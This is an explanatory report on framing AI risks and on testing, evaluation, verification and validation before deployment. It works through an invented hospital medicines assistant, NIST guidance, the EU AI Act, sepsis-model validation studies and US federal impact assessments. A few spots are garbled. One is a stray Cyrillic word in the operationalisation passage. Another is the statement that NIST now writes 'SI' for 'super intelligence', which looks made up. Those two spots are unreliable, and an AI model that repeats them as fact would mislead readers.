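# Framing the risks of AI systems and testing them before and after deployment

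## What go or no-go decisions and TEVV are

A go or no-go decision is a decision about whether to continue developing an AI system, release it, or keep it running. An organisation can release the system as it stands, change it and reassess it, restrict it to fewer people or tasks, or drop it. Testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) produce evidence for the decision.

Organisations do not always gather that evidence first, and some reach a no-go decision only after launch. In an undated draft, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes several AI systems that organisations deployed at some expense and then abandoned, or put on hold for long periods, when signs of trouble appeared.

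Suppose a hospital wants to offer discharged patients an assistant that answers questions about their medicines, such as whether to take a tablet with food or what to do about a missed dose. A software company has built the assistant on a general-purpose language model that it rents from an AI laboratory. The company is usually called the developer of the assistant, and the hospital, which puts it to use, is called the deployer. The assistant works in demonstrations, and the hospital's managers have to decide whether to offer it to patients. A wrong answer about a blood thinner could put someone back in hospital, while rejecting the assistant would leave patients with a paper leaflet and a busy phone line.

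### Four functions around one decision

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary guidance for organisations in this position. It divides the work into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. (NIST is revising the text, according to a notice above NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the web edition of the chapter on the functions.)

Govern concerns the organisation more than any one system. It covers policies, roles, training and how much risk the organisation will accept, and it makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about AI risk. In the hospital, the executives must therefore make the choice, rather than the software company or the IT department.

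Under Map, staff write down what the system is for, who will use it and where, which laws apply, what good and harm could follow, and how people will oversee the output. NIST expects an organisation to know enough by the end of this work to make an initial go or no-go decision, which can come before anyone has built anything. The decision may well be no-go, because staff also have to answer whether the problem needs AI at all. The hospital, for example, might find that most of its patients' calls concern one badly worded line in the discharge letter, and rewrite that line instead of using AI.

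Measure provides the evidence. Suppose a pharmacist asked during Map whether answers given to patients on several medicines would account for every medicine they take. Under Measure, that concern becomes a set of trial questions with realistic medicine lists and a rule for marking the answers.

In the Manage function, the organisation decides whether to proceed, which risks to treat first and what to do about those that remain. Evidence such as a 1% failure rate cannot settle whether to proceed until someone has set a risk limit, the level of risk or failure above which the system stays off. NIST says that where severe harm is already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, the organisation should safely stop development and deployment until it can manage the risk.

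Most users would begin with Map once Govern is in place, but NIST expects them to go back and forth between the functions, since a test can turn up a question that nobody thought of during Map. In 2023 NIST listed explicit go or no-go processes among the benefits it expected users to see, but left measuring the framework's effectiveness to future work. The framework is a sensible way to arrange the work, but when it was published it had no track record of improving decisions.

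### What the four words in TEVV mean

People who work on AI use the terms testing, evaluation, verification, and validation (TEVV) inconsistently. NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on TEVV, proposes a way to distinguish them. It treats evaluation as the general term, verification and validation as goals, and testing as a method, rather than treating the four as stages.

Evaluation is the general term for using a clear and documented method to determine, in numbers or in words, whether or how far something meets a set of criteria. A hospital that compares three suppliers' assistants to find the best one for its needs is evaluating them.

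Verification is evaluation meant to establish that what was built matches its specification, while validation is meant to establish that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. NIST takes both definitions from ISO 9000, the international vocabulary of quality management.

Testing is one of many methods of evaluation. As NIST uses the term, a test measures a characteristic by a strictly specified procedure that someone else could repeat. Scoring an assistant's answers to a fixed list of questions is a test, and so is sending it thousands of queries at once to measure how it performs under load. Open-ended interviews with patients are also a good way to evaluate, but they would usually not count as tests. Both tests and interviews can be used for verification or validation.

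A system can easily meet one of these goals without meeting the other. Suppose the hospital's specification has three requirements: an answer must agree with the official leaflet for the medicine, it must appear within five seconds, and any request to change a dose must go to the pharmacy's phone line. The company tests the assistant with 300 questions written by pharmacists. Every answer meets all three requirements, so the assistant passes verification.

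Hospital staff then try it with a few people who have just gone home. One of them asks how many of her heart tablets to take in the morning. The assistant answers two, as the leaflet directs. Her cardiologist had cut the dose to one, and the discharge letter says so. Another patient asks about "the small white one" and cannot supply the name that the assistant requests. It fails validation, although it has done everything in the specification. The fault lies in the specification, because nobody wrote down that answers must agree with the patient's own discharge letter. Further verification would not have found this, since every check would have compared the assistant with the same faulty document. (The opposite can happen too. An assistant that takes seven seconds breaks the specification, and perhaps no patient minds.)

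NIST concludes from this difference that validation requires knowledge of the use, the setting and the organisation's own needs. The software company can verify its assistant alone but needs the hospital's help to validate it.

### The model, the system and the service

Much of the confusion about test results arises because people don't specify whether they tested the model, the system or the service. The model is the trained network that turns one text into another. The system is the model plus everything the company has put around it: written instructions, a searchable store of medicine leaflets, filters and a screen to type into. The service includes the system as well as the pharmacists on the phone line, the letter sent to patients about the assistant, and whoever reads the complaints.

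A test result for the model does not carry over to the rest of the system. The laboratory may publish an excellent score on medical examination questions, but that score does not show whether the company's store holds this year's leaflets. NIST's own example of this mistake is an organisation that tries to measure a system's security by examining only the model, which leaves out the infrastructure.

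The parties also know different things. A model's developer knows the model well but is unlikely to know how resellers, service providers and end users will use it. End users know their needs and circumstances but lack the developer's technical knowledge. In the hospital's case, the company is between the developer and the end users. It can inspect its own instructions and leaflet store but not the laboratory's training data, and it cannot see the discharge letters unless the hospital connects them.

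NIST adds in the framework that deployers may not recognise that their use carries risks the developer did not see. Developers may also measure risk differently from deployers, or not disclose how they measured it. So the hospital has to base its decision about the whole service partly on other organisations' evidence about parts it cannot inspect.

### Why tests of AI yield probabilities

The hospital pharmacy's label-printing program produces the same label each time it is given the same prescription. Engineers can test its parts one by one and then together, and a test that passed last month should pass today unless someone has changed the software or the machine it runs on. Engineers can rely less on each of these properties when they test an AI system such as the assistant.

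First, the same question can get different answers, because language models commonly pick each next word partly by chance. Suppose the assistant gets a certain question wrong one time in twenty. A tester who asks it once has a 95% chance of seeing a correct answer. Even with five tries, the chance of seeing only correct answers is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, and the tester will then probably miss the problem.

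Patients can also phrase their questions in endless ways, so any test covers only a sample. The company's test produced 300 answers without an error. If the true error rate is *p*, and each question is an independent draw from what patients ask, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. At the conventional 95% level of confidence, the result therefore rules out only error rates above roughly 1%. If patients ask 20,000 questions a year, up to about 200 answers could still be wrong. In general, *n* trials without an error put the upper limit on the error rate near 3/*n*, so evidence for a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers without an error.

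Even that calculation overstates what the test shows, because it assumes that the questions resemble what patients really ask, and pharmacists wrote these. NIST warns of both problems. It says that probabilistic findings need samples that allow generalisation, and that the number of situations worth testing multiplies while time and money stay limited.

Engineers usually test a complicated product unit by unit, then test the connections between units. NIST says this is often difficult with AI because models behave unpredictably and their training data affects them in ways that are hard to trace. For example, the assistant's search function might find the right leaflets in every trial, and the model might summarise every leaflet correctly when it receives one at a time. The combined system could still fail if the search returns leaflets for two strengths of the same drug and the model blends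 them. NIST also regards formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, as generally out of reach for large models for now.

Goals such as "clear" and "helpful" are also hard to test because they can't be measured directly. An evaluator has to turn them into something observable, which researchers call operationalisation. NIST gives the example of user satisfaction, which an evaluator can либо break into small metrics that a machine can score or leave whole and ask users about in a survey. The metrics give more consistent results, but the survey captures more of what satisfaction is, though it costs more and is less precise. NIST concedes that TEVV may never fully address heavily debated goals, such as some that concern ethical behaviour.

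Test results also go out of date, because a system's surroundings change and some systems go on learning after release. In the hospital, a manufacturer may revise a leaflet, or the laboratory may replace the model underneath the assistant. After either change, the 300 answers come from an earlier version of the product.

The hospital's executives therefore receive a dated estimate with a margin of error. NIST wants evaluators to report the date and margin of error, along with what they could not measure and why they prioritized one objective over another.

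### Older roots and an unfinished standard

The terms in TEVV are older than today's AI. Software engineers have long taught verification as checking whether a product was built correctly, and validation as checking whether it was the right product to build. "Test and evaluation" is a term used in defence procurement. The US military makes much the same distinction between developmental testing, which checks equipment against its specification, and operational testing, in which service members use it under realistic conditions.

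NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* traces the agency's work on testing AI back to automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s. (NIST now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", where it used to write "AI".) The agency has since run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. Most of these evaluations measured accuracy and robustness, which suit tasks with a known right answer, such as matching fingerprints, better than they suit a conversation about medicines.

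The standard that would settle what the terms mean does not yet exist. NIST released an outline for it on 29 July 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice, *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing* (2025). The outline is part of a pilot project for "zero drafts", full preliminary texts that NIST prepares with public comment and then gives to standards bodies to try to save time. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) shows that staff were still turning the outline and the comments into text in March 2026. NIST created a task group for the TEVV draft that May, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. The project's first finished draft covered the documentation of models and datasets, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST's project page, updated on 14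 August 2026, still listed only the outline for TEVV.

NIST plans to send any draft to INCITS/AI, which represents the United States in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards. If the subcommittee takes up the draft, it will go through the usual consensus process, in which NIST will have no more say than any other contributor. The subcommittee is already involved in ISO/IEC 42119, a series on testing AI with two parts on red-teaming.

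The definitions could still change. NIST again invited comments on what the four terms mean with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft four-stage method for designing assessments. Verification and validation seem unlikely to change much, because both definitions come from an established ISO vocabulary. NIST judges that methods are changing too quickly to standardise, so it intends the finished standard to be a general framework with no prescribed tests. A hospital that follows it will still have to choose its own tests.

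## Defining the intended purpose and the conditions of use

An organisation cannot choose tests for a system without knowing what the system is for, so it starts by writing down the intended purpose. This is the use for which it designs or adopts the system, including the users, the setting and the conditions of use. Much of the practical advice on what to write comes from NIST's *Map*, the section of its online playbook on the Map function.

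In the invented hospital case, the software company's brochure might describe the assistant like this:

> An AI assistant that helps patients manage their medicines safely and relieves pressure on busy staff.

That would describe a reminder app equally well, or a program that adjusts insulin doses, and a tester could not derive a single pass-or-fail question from it. The hospital and the company could write this instead:

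> The assistant answers written questions in English from adults who left the hospital's general medical wards in the past 30 days. It covers how to take the medicines in their discharge letter: timing, food, storage and missed doses. Carers may ask on a patient's behalf. People use the assistant at home, on a phone, without staff present. The assistant relies on the discharge letter and the current official leaflets. It has no access to test results, later prescriptions or medicines bought without a prescription. It does not change doses, interpret symptoms or advise pregnant patients. It refers those questions to the pharmacy's phone line, and it tells anyone who describes an emergency to call an ambulance. Pharmacists read a sample of conversations each week, but they do not check answers before patients see them. The hospital assumes that discharge letters are correct and reach the assistant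 within an hour. It expects patients to make fewer mistakes with their medicines than they do with the leaflet and the phone line alone.

### What each part of the statement does

NIST wants a narrow task because its benefits and risks are easier to map. It contrasts chatbots that give templated answers along a set path with open-ended, public-facing chatbots, whose risks are hard to map and measure. The hospital's assistant falls between the two because its subject is narrow, but patients can type anything and a language model composes the replies. The hospital could narrow it further by offering a menu of questions with answers written by pharmacists. That version would be much easier to test but of little use to patients whose questions aren't on the menu.

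The harm a wrong answer does depends on who is using the assistant and where. A nurse on a ward might notice that a dose looks too high, while a patient alone at home probably would not. The assistant also affects people who never use it, such as the pharmacists, who get a call whenever it refers a question to them.

To define the human role, NIST asks whether the system will support human decisions or replace them. Here, nobody checks the system's answers before patients act on them. Readers of the brochure could easily assume that a pharmacist does, so the statement has to make clear that nobody does.

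The limits of a system's knowledge are harder to write down. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has bought ibuprofen and asks whether to take the warfarin with food. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of bleeding, but the letter doesn't mention ibuprofen. The assistant could answer the question about food correctly and still leave the patient in danger. Staff who have written down this limit can make the assistant ask about other medicines first. NIST expects testing to confirm or correct the limits the designers recorded.

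NIST also asks organisations to document settings and conditions outside the intended use. Most patients will never read a list of exclusions, so the hospital's statement also specifies what happens when someone asks an excluded question. The hospital relies on the assumptions without having established that they are true. Someone has to check them before launch and again later, because they can stop being true if, for example, a new records system delays the letters.

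### Turning the statement into requirements

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) breaks legal obligations into smaller requirements and pairs each one with a check that someone can carry out. It distinguishes controls, which examine procedures and documents, from tests, which examine how the system behaves. The same method works on a statement of purpose, and the hospital's statement yields at least three requirements.

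- **Where the letter and the leaflet give different doses, the assistant gives the dose in the letter.** Pharmacists can test this by writing trial letters with doses that differ from the leaflet, asking ordinary questions about them and marking the answers.
- **When a patient asks to change a dose, the assistant gives no dosing advice and refers the patient to the phone line.** Testers should ask indirectly as well as directly, for example "I feel fine now, so can I stop?"
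- **Each discharge letter reaches the assistant within an hour.** This needs a control rather than a test of the AI. Staff can compare last month's discharge times with the times at which the letters arrived.

Writing requirements also exposes gaps in the statement. A control for the second requirement would be to check that someone answers the phone line. If the line closes at 8 p.m., a patient who asks about a dose at 11 p.m. receives a number that nobody will pick up. The hospital then has to staff the line at night or add another route to the statement. (How many failures it will accept is a separate decision, which it makes when it sets its risk limits.)

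### The first no-go point

Once the statement is written, the hospital can make its initial go or no-go decision. NIST recommends checking whether an alternative without AI, or without any technology, would give more trustworthy results. In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an analysis for the US advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, Fergusson (2023) interprets this as advice to switch to the alternative if it remains more trustworthy after the organisation has tried to resolve the AI system's problems.

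The hospital's strongest alternative to the assistant might be a phone call from a pharmacist two days after discharge. If 400 patients go home each month and each call takes ten minutes, the calls would take about 67 hours of a pharmacist's time a month. The pharmacist could ask about the ibuprofen and notice when a patient sounds confused, but could not answer a question that occurs to the patient a week later. The hospital should compare those 67 hours with the full cost of the assistant, including the licence, the testing and the weekly review of conversations.

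The claimed benefit needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the company reports that calls to another hospital's pharmacy fell by 40% after the assistant was introduced. Calls may have fallen because patients got good answers, or because they got wrong answers that sounded complete. The hospital promises fewer mistakes with medicines in its statement, so the relevant evidence would be a count of those mistakes, together with a baseline showing the number patients make now. NIST suggests comparing systems with human performance and asking prospective users what benefit they see.

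NIST also tells organisations to flag latent incentives. For instance, if the hospital pays per conversation, the company earns more when the assistant keeps patients talking than when it sends them to a pharmacist. NIST says go or no-go decisions can draw on stakeholders' views but should stay independent of their financial and reputational interests. An organisation may also consider a no-go decision simply because the risks are too difficult to map.

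Organisations get less help with defining a system's purpose than with later stages. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that many responsible AI tools concentrate on technical stages such as statistical modelling and tend to neglect the value proposition, the stage at which someone establishes why the system is worth having.

### A sepsis model in different hospitals

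Even sound evidence of a benefit may come from a setting unlike the hospital's own. The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known example. Epic Systems, a US maker of patient-record software, released it in 2018 to score hospital patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that doctors need to treat early. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's sepsis prediction model (a test by outsiders on patients the developer had not used). It covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong's team found 0.63. The model caught 33% of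 sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Across several external validations, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Those figures are now out of date, because Epic released a revised model in 2022 that each hospital can tune to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. It outperformed the original at all four, with AUCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. The new model's AUCs were close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found at three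 sites of its own. The table gives Wong and colleagues' results with the alert threshold set at each site to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Visits with sepsis | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged visits with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.5% | 37 | 25% |
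| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 35 | 20% |

The revised model is much better, but its performance still varies from place to place. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet a smaller share of its flagged visits involved sepsis than at Oregon, because sepsis was rarer there. Of every 10,000 visits to MetroHealth, about 180 involved sepsis, and the model caught 108 of them. It also flagged about 4% of the other 9,820, adding about 390 false alarms. The model produced more false alarms at Oregon, but it also had far more sepsis cases to find, with 640 in every 10,000 visits.

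The sepsis studies also show why a purpose needs precise wording. "Predicts sepsis" doesn't specify whether the warning must come before a doctor suspects anything. The original model used antibiotics as a predictor, and doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. Wong and colleagues list this predictor among the possible reasons for the model's poor results. When they scored the revised model only on predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, its AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

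Conditions of use can also affect the main performance figures. Epic recommends disregarding scores from the first hour of a patient's evaluation if no blood count is available. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The AUCs in the table therefore leave out some of the patients who became ill fastest, which matters to a hospital that wants early warnings.

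### Purpose and misuse in EU law

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, a system's intended purpose affects which legal duties apply to it. This is the use that the provider (called the developer in this report) intends, including the specific context and conditions. The provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation all count as evidence of it. If the hospital were in the EU, the brochure's promise to help patients "manage their medicines safely" would count alongside the careful statement.

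Use outside the intended purpose is reasonably foreseeable misuse if the provider could reasonably expect the human behaviour, or the interaction with other systems, that may lead to it. An obvious example is a patient asking the assistant about her husband's tablets.

A system can count as high-risk, and so come under the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban, by either of two routes:

- **Listed uses.** The provider intends the system for a use in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients.
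- **Regulated products.** The system is a product covered by EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of one. The product must also need an assessment by an outside body.

The hospital's assistant could take the second route, because software counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. A program that only displays leaflets might fall outside this definition, but one that advises patients on their own treatment probably falls within it and may well need outside assessment.

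A provider cannot always avoid high-risk status by choosing a modest purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A system with a harmless purpose can also be a safety component. The guidelines give the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but it is a safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide to form. The guidelines are not binding, but lawmakers have since added a similar rule to the Act through the July 2026 amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

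That amendment also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems with a use listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those covered through Annex I. According to the amendment's preamble, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the reasons were late standards, late guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. By October 2026, only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated that month.

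### When the deployer changes the purpose

People tend to find new uses for an AI system after its release. Nurses on the hospital's wards might start asking the assistant about doses because it is quicker than looking them up. NIST calls this "off-label" use, a term from medicine for prescribing a drug for something its approval does not cover. It recommends that organisations review such uses and document their decisions, especially in high-risk settings. The nurses' use may turn out to be valuable, but the company tested the assistant on patients' questions about medicines in a discharge letter, so the tests did not cover nurses' questions about patients who are still on the ward and have no such letter.

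Under the EU AI Act, a deployer can take on a provider's duties by changing a system's intended purpose. Suppose the assistant was not high-risk when the company sold it, but the hospital then uses it to sort emergency patients by urgency. Annex III of the Act lists that use as high-risk, so the hospital would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to meet the legal requirements itself and, in practice, test the system again for the new use.

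The amended Act requires the original provider to help by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and a cautious company will presumably put that clause in every contract. A hospital that ignored the clause would have all the duties of a provider but no right under this rule to the information it needs to fulfil them, so it seems sensible to ask the company before changing the use. These rules also apply only from the postponed dates.

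### Models with no single purpose

The language model behind the hospital's assistant is also used to write software, draft contracts and help children with homework. Its developer cannot list every use, and validation makes little sense without a particular use in mind. Developers, regulators and deployers have three main ways of dealing with this problem, all of them incomplete.

A laboratory can set a use policy that prohibits some uses and attaches conditions to others, such as requiring professional review of medical advice. Such a policy warns customers away from known dangers, but permission to use a model for a task is not evidence that the model does it well. The policy also works only if the laboratory can detect violations. Under the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a general-purpose system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses,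 those uses would count as part of the system's intended purpose.

Another approach starts from what a model can do. A developer imagines how someone might cause serious harm with a particular ability, such as knowledge of how to make a pathogen, and tests whether the model has it. EU law partly takes this approach. According to the European Parliament's summary, the AI Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

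The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes commitments on managing systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. These requirements are useful for catastrophes identified in advance, but they don't cover a patient who gets the wrong advice about a missed dose, because an error of that size is not a systemic risk.

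The remaining option is to leave the assessment to the deployer, who at least has a purpose to assess. This mostly works for the hospital, since only the hospital and the company can write a statement like the one above and test against it. However, they cannot inspect the model's training, and every other hospital with a similar idea has to repeat the effort. For high-risk systems only, the Act will require a written agreement in which the supplier of a model specifies the information and technical access it will provide, which should reduce how much they don't know about the model.

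Assessment by deployers also misses people who use a general chatbot directly. A patient who finds the pharmacy's phone line busy may ask a public chatbot the same question about a missed dose. The company that runs the chatbot may have a use policy and tests for dangerous capabilities, but it probably has no statement of purpose that covers such questions, and it has never seen the patient's discharge letter.

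## Identifying the people affected and assessing impacts

A statement of purpose identifies the people who will use a system. An impact assessment also covers everyone else the system may affect. It documents who may benefit or be harmed, in what way, how much, and how likely each outcome is. Staff should write a first version before there is anything to test, because they need it to decide which tests are worth running.

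### Finding the people who never use the system

In the invented hospital case, a first list would probably contain patients, their carers and the pharmacists who take referred calls. People who never deal with the assistant are easy to leave out. To find them, staff can ask whose work will change once the assistant is running, and which older service might lose money or staff.

The hospital hopes the assistant will reduce phone calls. If it does, a manager may move one of the three pharmacists off the phone line. Patients who speak little English or have no smartphone would still depend on that line and would wait longer. Testing the assistant's answers could not reveal this harm, because it would occur even if every answer were correct.

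*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted patients' costs as a stand-in for how ill they were. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software scored Black patients as healthier than they were. The paper estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Patients who missed out had little chance to complain, since most would not have known that a score existed.

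NIST recommends consulting stakeholders from the earliest stage of design. It also suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from people outside the team. In a hospital, the most useful feedback may come from a receptionist, who knows which callers give up.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

For each group, staff then trace the steps between something the system produces and a benefit or harm. Suppose patients ask the assistant 20,000 questions a year and 5% of them concern blood thinners, which makes 1,000. If 1% of those answers are dangerously wrong, 10 patients a year receive one. Perhaps one in five acts on it without checking, and one in ten of those has a serious bleed or clot. The expected number of injuries is then

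1,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year,

or one every five years.

These are guesses a pharmacist might make at a first meeting, but writing them down shows where the hospital knows least. Pharmacists can use trial questions before launch to estimate the 1%, but not the share of patients who act on a wrong answer, because that depends on what people do at home. If that share is four in five instead of one in five, the estimate rises to 0.8 injuries a year.

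Staff need to calculate the benefits in the same way. Patients also injure themselves by guessing wrong when the phone line is busy, so a hospital that rejects the assistant accepts those injuries in place of the ones the assistant might cause.

The table below rates each harm by frequency and severity. A harm is rare if staff expect it less than once a year, occasional if they expect it up to once a month, and frequent above that. It is minor if it causes inconvenience, moderate if it causes real distress or extra treatment, and severe if it could put someone in hospital. Staff should keep the two ratings separate, because a single score can make a rare death look equivalent to a daily nuisance, and the two need quite different responses.

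| People affected | How they may gain or lose | Likelihood and severity of harm | Mitigation and owner | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients taking blood thinners | They get help at night, but wrong advice on a missed dose could cause a bleed or clot | Rare, severe | Use only wording that pharmacists have approved for missed doses (chief pharmacist) | Error rate on missed-dose questions, and how often patients act without checking |
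| Patients whose carers ask for them | The carer can help sooner, but may learn of a medicine the patient kept private | Occasional, moderate | Let patients choose at discharge whether a carer has access (privacy officer) | Whether the assistant reveals medicines to a carer without permission |
| Pharmacists on the phone line, who never use the assistant | They take fewer routine calls, but the remaining calls are longer and harder | Frequent, minor | Review the rota after a month (pharmacy manager) | Number and length of referred calls during a trial |
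| Patients who cannot use the assistant | They gain nothing, and wait longer if the phone line loses staff | Frequent, moderate | Keep phone staffing unchanged for a year (operations director) | Waiting times and abandoned calls, counted separately for callers who need an interpreter |

The hospital saves money and patients with smartphones get quicker answers, while the people in the last row are left worse off. An average across all patients would hide this. A privacy officer could not stop a cut in phone staff, so the owner of that risk should be someone who controls the rota and the budget.

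### Instruments for assessing impacts

Several public bodies have published their own versions of this procedure. NIST's, known as MAP 5, is voluntary and has no set form. An organisation estimates the likelihood and size of each benefit and harm, using the same scale for all its AI systems. The scale can be as simple as red, amber and green. NIST suggests using the estimates to decide how much testing a system needs.

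ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, gives more detailed guidance on when to assess a system, who should approve the result and how to record effects on individuals, groups and society. It contains only recommendations, but a companion standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, requires an impact assessment, and auditors can certify organisations against that standard.

Canadian federal departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they automate all or part of an administrative decision, such as one on a visa application. The assessment has around 65 questions about risk and 40 about safeguards. The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. Earning at least 80% of the points for safeguards reduces the risk score by 15%.

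Suppose a system scores 56% for risk. This puts it at Level III, where a human must make the final decision. If the department reports enough safeguards, the score is cut by 15% to 47.6%, which is Level II, where the system may decide without direct human involvement. The discount rewards precautions, but it also means that a department's answers about its own safeguards can remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision.

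In the EU, Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harms are likely, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. The duty covers the uses listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure. It would therefore not apply to the hospital's assistant if the assistant were high-risk only because it is a medical device. A public hospital that used the assistant to sort emergency patients would have to do the assessment.

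*Memo 25-21* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, requires US federal agencies to assess the impacts of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, health or access to public services. The agency must compare the AI's expected benefit with its existing process, judge whether the data suit the purpose, and document effects on privacy and civil rights, including the effects of not using AI. It must also estimate costs and set dates for reassessment. A reviewer from the same agency who did not help develop the system then comments on the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

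| Instrument | Who completes it | Main subject | Published? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's MAP 5 | Any organisation that chooses to | Likelihood and size of benefits and harms | No duty | The results inform a go or no-go decision and the choice of tests |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Any organisation that chooses to | Effects on individuals, groups and society | No duty | Nothing directly, but it helps with certification to ISO/IEC 42001 |
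| Canada's assessment | Federal departments | Scored questions on the decision, data and safeguards | Yes | The impact level sets the department's duties |
| EU Article 27 | Public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers | Risks to fundamental rights | A summary, for public bodies | The deployer notifies a regulator, from 2 December 2027 |
| OMB's memo | US federal agencies | Benefits, data, rights and costs | No duty to publish the assessment, only summaries of waivers and of decisions that a use is not high-impact | The agency must stop a high-impact use that does not comply |

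Mondaq's *Watch what the federal government does not what it says* lists patient diagnosis, risk assessment and treatment among the uses that OMB presumes are high-impact. A federal veterans' hospital that adopted the medicines assistant would probably have to treat it as high-impact, though the hospital might argue that patients, rather than the hospital, act on the answers.

### What US agencies did when assessments became compulsory

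Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply OMB's safeguards or stop using the AI. They publish inventories of their AI uses, so outsiders can see some of what they did.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, which agencies compiled before the deadline. Agencies had labelled 445 of these uses as high-impact, and more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed lacked some of the required information about risk. An empty field may mean unfinished paperwork rather than a missing safeguard, but in some cases the work itself was unfinished. MeriTalk reported before the deadline that the FBI had not completed an impact assessment for any of its nine high-impact uses.

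FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that the deadline had prompted some of them to act. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and took four others out of deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did not post its update until July.

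The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a records system. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies across the government listed 110 uses that OMB's rules presumed to be high-impact but that the agencies decided were not. That is about one for every four uses that kept the label.

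Many of these decisions depended on the words "principal basis". For example, FedScoop reported that DHS ruled a Palantir tool called ELITE was not high-impact because it only produces standardised address data. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) shows that the phrase was already part of the Biden administration's definitions in 2024. But according to Brookings, agencies at that time had to report details of uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes, which is a broader category. Brookings could match over 1,000 uses across the two years. Of those that agencies had earlier flagged as affecting rights or safety, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 removals by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight uses gained the label.

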